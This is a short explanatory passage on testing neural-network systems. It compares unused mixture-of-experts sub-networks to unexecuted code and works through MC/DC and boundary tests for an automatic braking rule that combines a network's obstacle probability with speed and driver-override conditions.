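Some large language models also contain real branches. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small component called a router sends each piece of text to a few of many sub-networks, and the rest don't run on it. A sub-network that no test has used resembles unexecuted code much more closely than a neuron with a low value does, although its weights are no easier to read.

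Pei and colleagues note that many systems combine networks with ordinary software. Suppose a car brakes automatically when a network outputs an obstacle probability of at least 0.9, the car is moving faster than 5 km/h, and the driver is not overriding the system. This rule has three conditions, so MC/DC needs at least four tests. Boundary tests at probabilities of 0.89 and 0.90 would catch the mistake of typing "more than 0.9" instead of "at least 0.9". The tester can feed these numbers into the rule without running the network. Checking that the network gives at least 0.9 for a real pedestrian at night requires a separate test with labelled images.
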